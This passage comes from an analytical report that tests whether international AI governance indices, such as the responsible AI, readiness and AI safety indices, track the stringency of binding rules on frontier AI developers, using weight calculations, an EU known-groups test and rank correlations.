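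$$80 \times 0.95 = 76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 80 \times 0.40 = 32$$

There is a good case for treating A and B differently, since the same text is likely to have more force in A. The Global Index gives a rule less credit when enforcement is weak, as Hofmann's definition of stringency does, so it comes closer to measuring stringency than an index that only adds up laws.

But the multiplier reflects a country's general institutions, not its supervision of AI. Suppose A has excellent courts and no AI regulator, while B is corrupt and censors its press but keeps inspectors inside its one frontier laboratory. A's multiplier would still be more than twice B's. Governments that are bad at protecting rights can be capable of controlling an industry they care about. The government actions pillar might correct some of this, but its score is also reduced using the same kind of general data.

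The multiplier also limits how much a country can raise its score by changing its AI law. With a multiplier of 0.40, B can never score more than 40, even with full marks on all 57 indicators. If the club's pass mark were 50, A would qualify with a raw score of 53, but B could not qualify with any raw score. The new frontier law would add at most 0.8 points to B's total under the framework indicator, while raising B's multiplier to 0.95 would add 44 points without any change to its AI rules. A club might be content to exclude countries with weak institutions, but then it could use the World Bank's data directly and give B the actual reason for its exclusion.

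Missing data add further error. Kumar and colleagues describe filling gaps with zeros or subregional averages, and warn that the averages may introduce bias. With averages, a country could gain or lose points because of its neighbours' policies. Kumar and colleagues also point out that relying on public documents may favour transparent governments over effective ones.

The first edition's main result was that most countries had done very little. About two-thirds scored 25 or less, and another quarter scored between 25 and 50. The Netherlands came first with 86. Of the countries covered, 39% had national AI strategies, but most of the strategies were not enforceable. Adams and colleagues conclude that having a framework for AI does not mean a country is promoting responsible AI. In a foreword, the head of the Paris Peace Forum, who has built an index himself, calls the methodology solid but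 compares all such methods to "the famous sausage factory".

### The second edition and the gap between rules and practice

The second edition, which the Global Center on AI Governance published in July 2026, covers 135 countries and evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* lists three new pillars: AI policy, which includes both rules and their implementation; civil society engagement; and enabling conditions. The indicators fall into five dimensions, covering AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

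The new edition's main improvement for assessing stringency is that it distinguishes more clearly between having a framework and carrying it out. Researchers looked for concrete signs of implementation, such as oversight bodies, budgets, monitoring systems, standards and consultations. They found some in only 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South.

Even so, implementation in this sense is a weaker test than enforcement. A budget or consultation can show that officials are working on a policy, but not that any company has had to change what it does. In Africa, the Global Center found signs of implementation for 66% of frameworks on labour and skills, but for only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. One likely reason is that a government can implement a skills policy by paying for courses, which is much easier than making a company act against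 its wishes. A high implementation rate may therefore be partly due to governments choosing easy policies.

The figures on legal force matter even more for a club. Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, 164 were non-binding. The other 51, spread across 135 countries, covered subjects from children's rights to procurement. If each policy area that a framework covers is counted as a separate case, 78% of cases in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Countries in the Global South nearly doubled the average number of topics their frameworks covered, from 2.5 to 4.7, but mostly in soft law, meaning non-binding principles, strategies and guidance. A count of topics would show them catching up fast, even though developers there may have hardly any new obligations.

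The Global Center also has different priorities from a club concerned with severe risks from frontier models. It reports that safety and security is among the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but criticises much of this work for concentrating on technical safeguards and neglecting human harms. Its examples include government misuse of AI, of which it found credible evidence in 35 countries, and misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. A club formed to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, for example, would want the technical safeguards that the Global Center considers overemphasised, and might give no weight to a country's record on public procurement.

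None of the indicators the Global Center names when presenting the results specifically covers binding duties on frontier developers. A frontier AI law would presumably count under trust and safety, alongside much else. Norway leads the new ranking with 75 points out of 100, compared with 53 for the United States, 44 for China and an average of about 35. Its lead reflects its overall performance across five broad dimensions, including the government's own use of AI.

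The Global Center calls the index a research and advocacy initiative, meant to show policymakers where laws and institutions are weak and help civil society hold governments to account. It seems well suited to that. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the governments of Australia and New Zealand have cited the index, as have the OECD and UNICEF's research office. The Center also planned to release all the evidence as open data. This evidence could be more valuable to a club than the score, because the club's analysts could read only the binding rules on safety.

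### What counts as governance in the readiness index

Earlier editions of the Government AI Readiness Index focused on public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) broadened the focus to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They argue that public services are only one route to those benefits, that governments must also limit the harm AI does, and that governments using the index want recommendations on all of this.

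The new edition scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. The pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Most of this has little to do with rules for developers. AI infrastructure, for example, covers computing capacity and data, while development and diffusion covers the maturity of the AI industry and the supply of skilled people.

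Iida and colleagues define the governance pillar more loosely than its name suggests. A government does well to the extent that it has clear principles for how people develop and adopt AI while protecting rights and the interests of society. It should also promote these principles through its own practices and structures, support others in applying them, and provide "an adaptive environment for regulatory compliance" on AI. A government could do much of this without any binding rules for private companies, by publishing principles, following them in its own departments and helping firms comply with existing general law.

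Iida and colleagues accept this deliberately. They write that some governments may choose a legal framework for AI while others use soft law to meet similar goals, and they try not to favour either route. That is sensible for an index of readiness, since a voluntary programme may be the quickest way for a small country to get hospitals and schools using AI safely. Such a programme could even produce some stringency in practice, if companies follow the guidance because they expect legislation otherwise. But a club would need to know whether a developer can refuse to comply, and an index that treats the two routes as alternatives is designed so that its scores don't depend on this.

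The resilience pillar comes closest to addressing severe risk. It includes whether a government actively monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security as AI advances. This work is valuable, and a government that does it well may legislate sooner, but it does not require developers to change what they do. None of the six pillar definitions mentions binding duties on frontier or other developers.

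How much the new frontier law would add to the score depends on the weights, but each of the 69 indicators carries on average only 1.4 points out of 100. The law could even lower the score if it led a laboratory to move abroad, because the country might then lose points for its AI industry, skilled workforce and computing capacity. A readiness index should reflect that loss, but a measure of stringency should not fall because a company left to avoid a strict law.

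Strength in other areas can also hide an absence of governance. If the six pillars have equal weight, as the three pillars did in 2024, a country with 90 points in five pillars and zero in governance would score 75. The United States comes first in the 2025 edition, and Iida and colleagues attribute its position to its private companies, research institutions and computing infrastructure, without mentioning its rules for AI developers.

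They rank China 8th, up from 23rd, but believe a complete picture would put it higher, because its government discloses little about its initiatives and outsiders have limited access to data on how the country uses AI. This gap is a minor problem in a general survey of 195 governments. In a club meant to control frontier AI, it would affect one of the two most important decisions, because China and the United States have the most important frontier developers.

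The index is useful as a survey. It covers almost every country and explains how each pillar should lead to public benefits, so a ministry can see whether it lacks data, skills or a coherent policy. Oxford Insights reports that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark.

### Democratic values and economic preparedness

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit organisation, scores countries on 12 questions in its AI and Democratic Values Index. According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the index is meant to compare national AI policies, assess progress and identify trends. The questions cover, for example, whether a country has endorsed international AI principles, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, and whether an independent body oversees AI. None of the 12 covers binding duties on frontier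 developers. The new frontier law might improve the score on the oversight question, if its regulator were independent, but that question is worth only a twelfth of the total. A country can do well on several others by signing declarations and following up with fairly light steps. Tech Policy Press' *Key findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* reports that countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East made notable progress in implementing the UNESCO recommendation by completing its readiness assessment. Completing the assessment informs a government but places no new duties on its AI companies. The text behind CAIDP's scores runs to almost 1,500 pages, with more than 7,000 footnotes and over 1,000 contributors, and an official would learn far more about a country's policy from its chapter than from its score.

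The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is even further from measuring safety law. It measures how ready economies are to adopt AI, and covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The regulation and ethics part rests mainly on perceptions of how effective a government is and how well its legal system adapts to digital business models. No indicator concerns binding duties on frontier developers. A country that exempted its AI laboratories from most rules might well do better on a question about adaptability, because business people would find its law accommodating. General legal quality is reasonable to include for economists who want to know which countries are likely to gain from AI and which may fall behind. The IMF's *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, a set of slides from a 2024 forum, describes a different index,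 which covers 175 countries and 40 criteria. It does treat AI laws and policies as one of its four areas, but the others are ethical guidelines, skills and education, and stakeholder involvement, so strict law would again be a small part of the total.

### Whether a broad score could serve as a proxy

A defender of these indices could argue that countries that govern AI well in general may also regulate frontier developers well, so a broad score might be a decent proxy even without an indicator for frontier law. The OECD makes a similar assumption about the areas its own index omits.

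A missing theme may not matter very much if countries' scores on other themes predict their scores on it well. There is some evidence for this in the Global Index. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between scores on data protection and transparency, and of 0.87 between accountability and technical robustness. These are much higher than any of the correlations between the OECD's index and other measures of environmental stringency.

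Some of this agreement probably comes from the method, because the multiplier reflects a country's general institutions and so pushes all of the country's theme scores up or down together. If the raw scores on two themes were unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the same multiplier, spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, applied to both, the adjusted scores would still have a correlation of about 0.24. That is far below 0.94, so the multiplier cannot explain most of the agreement.

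The difference between rich and poor countries probably accounts for the larger part of the correlation. Kumar and colleagues report average scores of 64 for the countries they class as developed, 28 for developing countries and 3 for underdeveloped ones. With gaps that wide, almost any two measures of state capacity will be correlated across 138 countries. But a club's hard decisions would mostly concern countries with functioning governments and enough money to buy advanced chips in quantity. Among those countries the correlation could be much weaker, just as height predicts basketball ability less well among professional players than in the general population.

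Japan scored fairly low on government frameworks and high on government actions. Slovenia did the opposite, and their totals were similar. Adams and colleagues take this as a sign that there are many pathways to responsible AI. That may be true, but a club that saw only the totals could not tell which country had more of its policy written into law.

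## What an index of AI safety itself counts

Safety was a small part of every index in the last section, so a law on frontier developers could barely change a country's score. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo et al., 2025) covers only safety, and scores 40 countries on how ready they are to deal with AI safety problems. The United States came first with 76.0 points out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Denmark scored 19.1 and Belgium 17.1. Yi Zeng, who led the work, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Chinese national and municipal research funds paid for the index. There seems to have been no second edition, as Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry, *AGILE Index on Global AI Safety Readiness*, still describes the version of February 2025.

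### Twelve dimensions and their sources

The index has six pillars and 12 dimensions. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of the invented frontier law from the previous section.

| Pillar | Dimension | Source | Likely effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity | A UN agency's Global Cybersecurity Index | Little or none |
| | AI safety incidents | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Might lower the score |
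| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks and labs | The team's own search | Higher only if the law creates an institute |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations | The team's own search | Higher |
| | Technical and policy frameworks | The team's own search | Higher only if guidance follows |
| Research | Publications | A computer science bibliography | None |
| | Patents | World Intellectual Property Organization | None |
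| International participation | Government, industry, and academia and civil society (three dimensions) | Ten declarations and meetings | None |
| Existential safety | Government | The team's view of each government's strategy | Probably higher |
| | Industry | Grades for AI companies | Slow and indirect |

The team gives no weights for the pillars. If they count equally, as they do in the same team's wider AGILE Index, the dimension for laws is worth 8.3 points. The government's part of existential safety is worth 10, because it makes up 60% of its pillar. The invented law could then raise a score by as much as 18 points, far more than in any of the broader indices. On paper, this is the most promising index for a club.

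In the published scores, though, the 10 points for existential safety made no difference, because the team found that none of the 40 governments had a strategy and gave them all zero. The other 40% of that pillar comes from company grades by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. These covered six companies in three countries, and the best grade was Anthropic's D+. The newer grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) would change little, because D+ is still the best existential safety grade, now shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies get an F. A country with no graded company presumably gets no points from this part of the pillar, however strict its law.

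The research pillar mostly reflects how many computer scientists a country has and what they work on. China produced 28.8% of the safety papers and the United States 28.1%. One of the main topics was privacy and data security, which has little to do with severe risks from frontier models.

None of the ten international activities that the index counts binds a developer. Two are declarations on military AI, one is a short public statement on AI risk that individuals signed, and three are meetings between scientists. The United States gets credit for all ten and Denmark for none.

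Safety institutes seem to affect the ranking a great deal. The index's appendix lists one for nine countries, including all of the top eight. The ninth is Argentina, whose president later pitched it as a regulation-free haven for AI. It ranks 13th, ahead of ten of the 13 EU members covered, although it has no law or framework in the appendix and took part in none of the ten activities. Its one entry is an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", which links to a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime. If the pillars count equally and the unit earned full marks, it supplied 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points, and without it Argentina would have come last.

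### Why more incident reports mean a lower score

The OECD monitor finds AI incidents in news coverage, and a country's score falls as its incident count rises. The team explains that a low score means more exposed safety problems and more pressure to govern. Tracking this is reasonable, but averaging it into a measure of readiness is odd, since a country under pressure may be responding well.

The counts also depend heavily on what journalists write about. The monitor lists 366 incidents worldwide for 2022 and 3,902 for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. AI use grew quickly that year, but much of the tenfold rise surely came from increased press coverage. A country will therefore tend to lose points if it has a large, free press that investigates AI companies, and will look safe if nobody reports its failures.

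The invented law could therefore lower the country's score in the same year that it began to work. It requires developers to report serious incidents, and if the regulator published the reports, newspapers would cover them and the count would rise.

### The laws in the appendix

The appendix names a law or regulation for 14 of the 40 countries. None of the 14 is specifically about AI, and 11 are about cybersecurity or cybercrime. Britain and Australia get credit for their online safety acts, which deal with harmful content. The entry for the United States is S.754, a 2015 Senate bill that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the government. Six of the entries, including S.754, are bills, and the appendix doesn't show which became law.

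The appendix does not list the EU AI Act for any country, although the Act had been in force since August 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, which might justify leaving it out. But the only law listed for any EU member is a German one from 2015 on the security of information technology, and it placed no duties on frontier developers either.

The appendix also leaves out China's own rules on generative AI and lists its Cybersecurity Law instead, so national bias does not explain these choices well. South Korea's entry is a cybersecurity bill, although the country had passed a general AI law six weeks before the index came out. One possible explanation is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for AI safety law could easily turn up cybersecurity law. The Spanish word *seguridad* also has both meanings, which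 may be why Argentina's unit was included.

If the team had given the 12 EU members without a listed law full marks for the AI Act, each would have gained 8.3 points, with equally weighted pillars. Denmark would rise from 37th to 22nd, about level with Russia, but would still be nearly 49 points behind the United States. The omission therefore distorts the ranking among middling countries, but the gap between them and the leaders comes mainly from institutes, frameworks, research and summits. The index mentions the EU's AI Office as a safety institution but leaves it off its list of national institutions, so Denmark and Belgium appear to get no points for that either.

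There are smaller errors too. The main text lists New Zealand, but not Singapore, among the nine countries with both a law and a framework. The appendix lists Singapore as having both and New Zealand as having no law, so a reader cannot tell which version the scores follow.

The team acknowledges part of this, writing that most of the laws are mainly about cybersecurity and information security and that AI safety laws are still scarce. But readers of the ranking see only the score, so they may think a country has AI safety laws when it has only cybersecurity laws.

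The team also says that the index is meant to help countries recognise their own deficiencies, not to sort them into "paragons or laggards". Many of the faults matter less for that purpose. A Belgian official can learn from the index that Belgium has no safety institute of its own, and already knows about the AI Act. A club would be using the scores to sort countries, which the team disclaims, although the team somewhat encouraged this by publishing the countries in rank order.

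### The same team's wider index

Five months later, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 40 countries on AI governance in general, using four pillars, 17 dimensions and 43 indicators. It counts a regional law as national law in any country that implements it, so it gives EU members full marks for the EU AI Act, for which the same research group's earlier index gave them nothing.

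This index scores laws more carefully. A comprehensive national AI law in force earns 100 points on its indicator, and a published draft earns 50. South Korea's law also earned 50 because it had passed parliament but not taken effect. State and provincial laws earn no points.

These points hardly affect the total, however. The comprehensive law is one of three indicators in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, which is one of four. It therefore carries a weight of

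$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{84}$$

or 1.2%. The number of data centres carries 2.8%, because the first pillar measures how developed a country's AI is. AI incidents, which again count against a country, carry 12.5%, since they are the only indicator in a dimension that makes up half its pillar. On this formula a country's incident record matters more than ten times as much as whether it has a comprehensive AI law.

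The invented frontier law would not count as comprehensive, because it covers only frontier developers. It would count as a law for a particular field of AI, but a country gets full marks on that indicator for having any such law. Eleven of the 40 countries already have one, mostly on self-driving cars or generative AI. The United States is among the countries with early rules on self-driving cars, so a strict federal law on frontier models would probably add nothing to its legislation score.

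China overtook the United States for first place in this edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to laxer American policy on AI legislation, citing, for example, the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which left the country drafting a replacement. That suggests the American score on this item fell from 100 points to 50, but their methodology uses the United States as its example of a country that scores 100. Even if the score did fall, this would lower the country's overall score by only 0.6 points and leave it level with China on this item, because China was also still drafting a national AI law. Unless the two countries were almost tied, something else must have changed the order.

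When a country's figure for an indicator is missing, the team multiplies last year's figure by the indicator's average growth across all countries. If there is no figure for last year, it fills the gap from the country's own scores on related items. Suppose a country would score 80, 80 and 20 on the three indicators of a dimension, for an average of 60. If the third figure is missing, the method fills in 80, and the country's score for the dimension rises to 80. Filling gaps this way is sensible if figures go missing at random, but it raises a country's score whenever the missing figure would have been low.

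### The Fudan index

Two newer projects came out in the summer of 2026. The first is the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), the university's president describes the Center as backed by the central and Shanghai governments. The United States scores 77.5, China 71.4 and France, in third place, 57.6. The average across 40 economies is 39.3.

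The index weights four dimensions equally: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The full report in Chinese, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), lists the 37 indicators under them. The three closest to safety, grouped under the heading "trustworthy", are the number of AI incidents (again reverse-scored), a score for governance tools, and the governance pillar of the Government AI Readiness Index. Each makes up 4.2% of the total score. None covers binding duties on frontier developers, and the third, like the readiness index itself, treats binding law and voluntary guidance alike. The Center fills gaps in the data with values from the most similar countries, and some of its other figures are estimates.

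A strict safety law could lower a country's score on at least two indicators. Countries earn points for the number of open-weight models they supply, which anyone can download and modify, and for how permissive the licences are. A government that banned the open release of its most dangerous models could lose points on both. The Center wants to reward countries for sharing AI with poorer ones, and open models are a cheap way to do that. A club worried about misuse could well want to reward countries for restricting open release instead.

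### A map that a language model keeps up to date

The second project is an interactive map built by one software engineer in Chile. *AI Regulation Map* (Ria, 2026) describes how it scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Three of these make up a "maturity index": how advanced a country's regulation is, how many policy tools it uses, and how well it enforces its rules. Each is the average of four sub-indicators. The language model Claude researches the countries, and a monthly automated process has it research again any country whose record is old or uncertain. Where the OECD's policy database has records for a country, Claude bases its scores on them.

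The maturity index scores enforcement separately, on a scale from rules that exist only on paper to routine audits and published penalties. None of the larger indices has quite this measure, though enforcement is what a club most needs to know about. The rest of the index mostly measures breadth. A 5 for regulation means comprehensive binding rules across all sectors, as in the EU, so a country with a very strict law for frontier developers alone would score lower.

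A score of 5 also means that a country is level with the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time. Ria points out that a country's score can therefore drop without any change in its law, as it can under min-max rescaling.

Ria acknowledges that the scores are unaudited, that Claude can misread or miss things, especially in some languages, and that she has no background in policy. Errors are easier to find than in most of the larger indices because the data and the prompt are public and each country has a confidence label.

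### How reliably language models code law

If models can do this work well, an index could cover every country cheaply and stay current. There is good evidence that they can code ordinary political texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models and three PhD students. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models and the students also tended to disagree over the same ambiguous texts, and clearer coding instructions reduced disagreement among both. Badly defined indicators may therefore be a bigger problem than the choice of coder.

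Statutes are harder, because the answer may depend on a definition or an exception many pages away. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Their answer key was a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. The commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis got 58% and 64% right, and STARA, a research tool built for statutes, got 83%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. The tools missed relevant provisions, confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions.

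Some of STARA's apparent errors were the lawyers' mistakes. In five states, it found self-employment programmes, or laws authorising them, that the official survey had missed, and after such corrections its accuracy rose to 92%. Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the commercial tools may also be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest. Current models are probably more accurate still.

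A machine-coded index with 92% accuracy would still contain many errors. If a model answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each country, and its errors were independent, it would get all 12 right for only 37% of countries. That is quite good for a world map, but less acceptable if a country could lose access to chips over one wrong answer.

Running several models and taking the majority answer would catch some errors, but not those the models share. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), three models from different companies coded privacy policies, and all three agreed 78.3% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the coding is reproducible, not that it is correct, because the models were probably trained on similar data and may misread legal text in the same way.

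A club could also assess fewer countries more carefully. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines the primary legal texts provision by provision and records confirmed absences as well as the provisions that exist. Outside reviewers helped verify the findings for particular jurisdictions. This method is much slower than updating data on 196 countries every month, but a club would need to assess only the countries that applied.

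## Do the scores match what the law requires?

An index with badly chosen indicators could still rank countries correctly if those with strict rules happened to score well on them. We can check this by looking at the scores of countries whose laws are already known.

The European Union offers the best test of this because its 27 member states share one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, under the AI Act, and the European Commission enforces those rules centrally. The developer of a frontier model has the same duties in Croatia as in Ireland. A valid measure of frontier stringency should therefore give all 27 states nearly the same score. This known-groups test is fairly lenient, since an index would pass it even if it scored all 27 much too high.

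### Twenty-seven countries under one law

The governance pillar of the Government AI Readiness Index fails this test by a wide margin. The 2025 scores published by Iida and colleagues range from 70.64 for Croatia to 94.57 for Ireland. Across the 27 EU countries, the mean is 83.3, the median is 84.2, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is 7.9.

Whether 7.9 is large depends on how much scores vary among countries that don't share a law. Slovakia, the lowest-ranked EU member on the overall readiness index, is 73rd, so the top 73 countries are the 27 members and 46 others. The governance scores of those 46, which include the United States, China, Kenya and Qatar, have a standard deviation of 10.1. EU members' scores vary only about a fifth less, even though the members have the same frontier law and the same regulator. They do score higher on average, at 83.3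 against 75.8, which is slight evidence in the index's favour, but that gap is smaller than one standard deviation within the EU.

Some individual comparisons are stranger. Czechia ties with Russia at 74.14. Slovakia and Slovenia tie with the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Mauritius and Peru at 72.50. Saudi Arabia, which Belfield mentions as a large chip importer without an effective regime for frontier AI, scores 93.21, higher than 23 of the 27 EU members. Argentina scores higher than 14 of them, including Finland and Sweden.

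The scores in the other two main candidates match the law no better. The 13 EU members in the *Global Index for AI Safety* score between 17.1 (Belgium) and 54.5 (France), with a standard deviation of 12.4. They average 27.4, while the 27 countries outside the EU average 37.7. The index leaves the AI Act off its list of laws, so there is little reason to expect higher scores for countries that have it.

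EU members' scores differ by at least 10.8 points in the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance announced exact scores only for the leading countries in each region, but Italy has 72.71 and Bulgaria ranks just below Chile, which has 61.91. The order of EU members also differs from their order on readiness governance, where Slovenia is more than 15 points behind Estonia and Spain. In the Global Index, Slovenia ranks 8th in the world, ahead of both. Norway, which ranks first, is not in the EU.

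EU member states share the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so Ireland's 24-point lead over Croatia on the readiness index has almost nothing to do with the duties of frontier developers, which are what matter to a club concerned with frontier AI. Timing doesn't explain the spread in scores either, because all 27 come from the same edition and the rules for these models took effect across the EU on the same day. Ireland may well deserve its lead for other reasons. Member states enforce other parts of the Act themselves, such as most of the rules for AI in hiring, and some have set up their authorities faster than others. They also differ in how they use AI in their own ministries, which the governance pillar covers.

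### Comparing three rankings

We can also test the indices by comparing them, since two that both measured stringency well would rank countries in roughly the same order. The table covers the 16 countries that appear in all three indices and for which the Global Center announced an exact score. Brackets show each country's rank among the 16.

| Country | Responsible AI, 2026 | Readiness governance pillar, 2025 | AI safety, 2025 |
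|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.7 (1) | 94.0 (3) | 22.8 (13) |
| Italy | 72.7 (2) | 85.8 (7) | 27.7 (10) |
| Ireland | 71.4 (3) | 94.6 (1) | 22.4 (14) |
| France | 70.3 (4) | 90.0 (6) | 54.5 (7) |
| Netherlands | 69.6 (5) | 94.2 (2) | 40.2 (9) |
| Brazil | 63.3 (6) | 78.2 (12) | 26.0 (11) |
| Chile | 61.9 (7) | 53.5 (16) | 22.1 (15) |
| Australia | 56.4 (8) | 79.0 (10) | 49.3 (8) |
| Japan | 55.7 (9) | 80.5 (9) | 66.6 (4) |
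| Canada | 55.2 (10) | 76.9 (13) | 60.1 (6) |
| Colombia | 54.7 (11) | 67.1 (15) | 19.6 (16) |
| United States | 53.3 (12) | 82.5 (8) | 76.0 (1) |
| South Korea | 47.7 (13) | 90.7 (5) | 70.3 (3) |
| New Zealand | 45.8 (14) | 71.9 (14) | 25.9 (12) |
| Singapore | 45.2 (15) | 78.3 (11) | 65.1 (5) |
| China | 43.6 (16) | 91.1 (4) | 72.7 (2) |

A rank correlation summarises how well two of these columns agree. For each country, take the difference $d$ between its two ranks and square it. With $n$ countries and no ties, the correlation is

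$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Norway is 1st for responsible AI and 13th for safety, so it contributes $12^2 = 144$. All 16 countries together contribute 1,030, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 1030}{16 \times 255} = -0.51$$

The responsible AI index and the safety index tend to rank these countries in opposite orders. Readiness governance has a correlation of 0.36 with responsible AI and 0.26 with safety.

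With 16 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the two positive figures could easily be chance and the negative one only just reaches that threshold. The 16 countries are also regional leaders, not a random sample. But two good measures of the same thing should have a correlation of perhaps 0.8 or more, and a true correlation that high would be very unlikely to produce any of these three results. Across all 40 countries in the safety index, the correlation between readiness governance and safety is 0.20.

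Levy Yeyati's *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) found much the same with complete scores from earlier editions. The average correlation among five well-known AI and digital indices was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added the first Global Index on Responsible AI and the AGILE Index, the wider governance index from the team behind the safety index. India's best and worst ranks across the seven were 61 places apart, and China's were 31 apart. Gaps like these partly reflect how many countries each index covers. The United States varied by only four places, but it does not rank highly everywhere. MLex's *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index* reports that it is in the middle of the rankings in an annual survey of AI policies that protect democracy and human rights.

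Because of such disagreement, a club's choice of index could determine which of two countries it considers better governed. On responsible AI, the Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64 and South Korea 47.69, although South Korea has passed a binding AI act. On readiness governance, South Korea scores 90.73 and the Kyrgyz Republic 30.98. The club could not learn from either score what either country requires of a frontier developer.

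### Different purposes and different dates

One fair defence of these indices is that they were not designed to measure the same thing. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes its index as a complement to indices of capacity and readiness, with a specific focus on human rights. Safety and security is one of its 17 policy indicators. The index also deducts points from countries whose governments use AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, a category that overlaps with surveillance. A government can use AI to spy on its citizens and still regulate its AI laboratories strictly, so a rights index and a safety index should sometimes score it differently.

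This reply is correct, and it means that the indices do not contradict one another. But if the three measure three different things, at most one of them can be measuring stringency, and the club would still need some other reason to believe that one does. The EU test suggests that none does. Different purposes also do not fully explain why the scores differ. When Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research, the average correlation was still just 0.58.

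The indices also describe different periods. The safety index came out in February 2025, six months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The evidence for the responsible AI index ends in September 2025, when South Korea's act had passed but was not yet in force. That may have lowered South Korea's score, and the country could well place above the Kyrgyz Republic in the next edition.

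However, publication dates cannot explain the larger disagreements. Norway ranks first in the world on responsible AI but 28th of 40 on safety, and it passed no frontier AI law between the two editions that could explain the gap. Chile ranks 14th in the world on responsible AI but last on readiness governance among the 40 countries in the safety index, even though the responsible AI and readiness indices came out only six months apart.

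### What the scores follow instead

Within the EU, differences in the readiness index's governance scores must come from something other than frontier law. The scores tend to be higher in countries with more AI industry. Across the 27 members, the rank correlation between governance and the index's pillar for development and diffusion is 0.66. This doesn't show that industry causes good governance or the reverse, since large, rich countries tend to have more of both.

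The safety index also follows the development of the AI industry. Across its 40 countries, its ranking has a correlation of 0.67 with the development and diffusion pillar, compared with the 0.20 for governance. This is probably because the index counts safety papers, patents, institutes and company activity, which countries with a large AI sector produce more of. Such countries may well be better prepared for AI safety problems, but their rules aren't necessarily strict.

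The responsible AI index does not share this problem. Across the 16 countries in the table, its correlation with the industry pillar is −0.34, and Levy Yeyati found a correlation of −0.44 between the index's first edition and Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool. But the index seems to follow wealth and the general quality of government. In the new edition, countries in the Global North average 55 points and those in the Global South 27. One of its three pillars includes the rule of law, device affordability, low-carbon energy and peacefulness, none of which constrains an AI developer. Norway does well on all of them.

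AGILE Index scores also have a generally positive correlation with GDP per capita, according to Zeng and colleagues. On the pillar for governance instruments, which includes laws, high-income countries average 58 points and other countries average 38.

But income is far from a complete explanation. Levy Yeyati calls the link with GDP per capita mostly weak, although the correlations he reports to support this cover only innovation and research and range from 0.01 to 0.70. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, 24 countries do better on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index than their economies would predict. One is Rwanda, a low-income country with a Responsible AI Office and a privacy law that meets international standards. Rwanda also scores 78.75 on the readiness index's governance pillar, higher than eight EU members. Evidently, even poor countries can raise these scores through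 policy. The policies that raised Rwanda's scores are worthwhile, but they are not rules for frontier developers.

The readiness index may be best described as a measure of general quality of government. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between its overall score in an earlier edition and the IMF index, which means the two share about 86% of their variation ($0.93^2$). The IMF index has no indicator for duties on frontier developers. Anything the readiness index adds about AI law must therefore be part of the remaining 14%, along with everything else the two measure differently.

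*Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?* compared the readiness scores of 97 countries from 2021 to 2024 with the Chandler Good Government Index, a general ranking of how well governments work. Countries with higher readiness scores had clearly better governments. But once the analysis controlled for fixed differences between countries, a rise in a country's readiness was no longer associated with better government. Four years is a short time for government to improve, so readiness may still have an effect. But the result suggests that much of the readiness score reflects lasting features of a country, such as a competent civil service, and that a new law would be hard to detect in the score.

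### The argument over the World Bank's governance indicators

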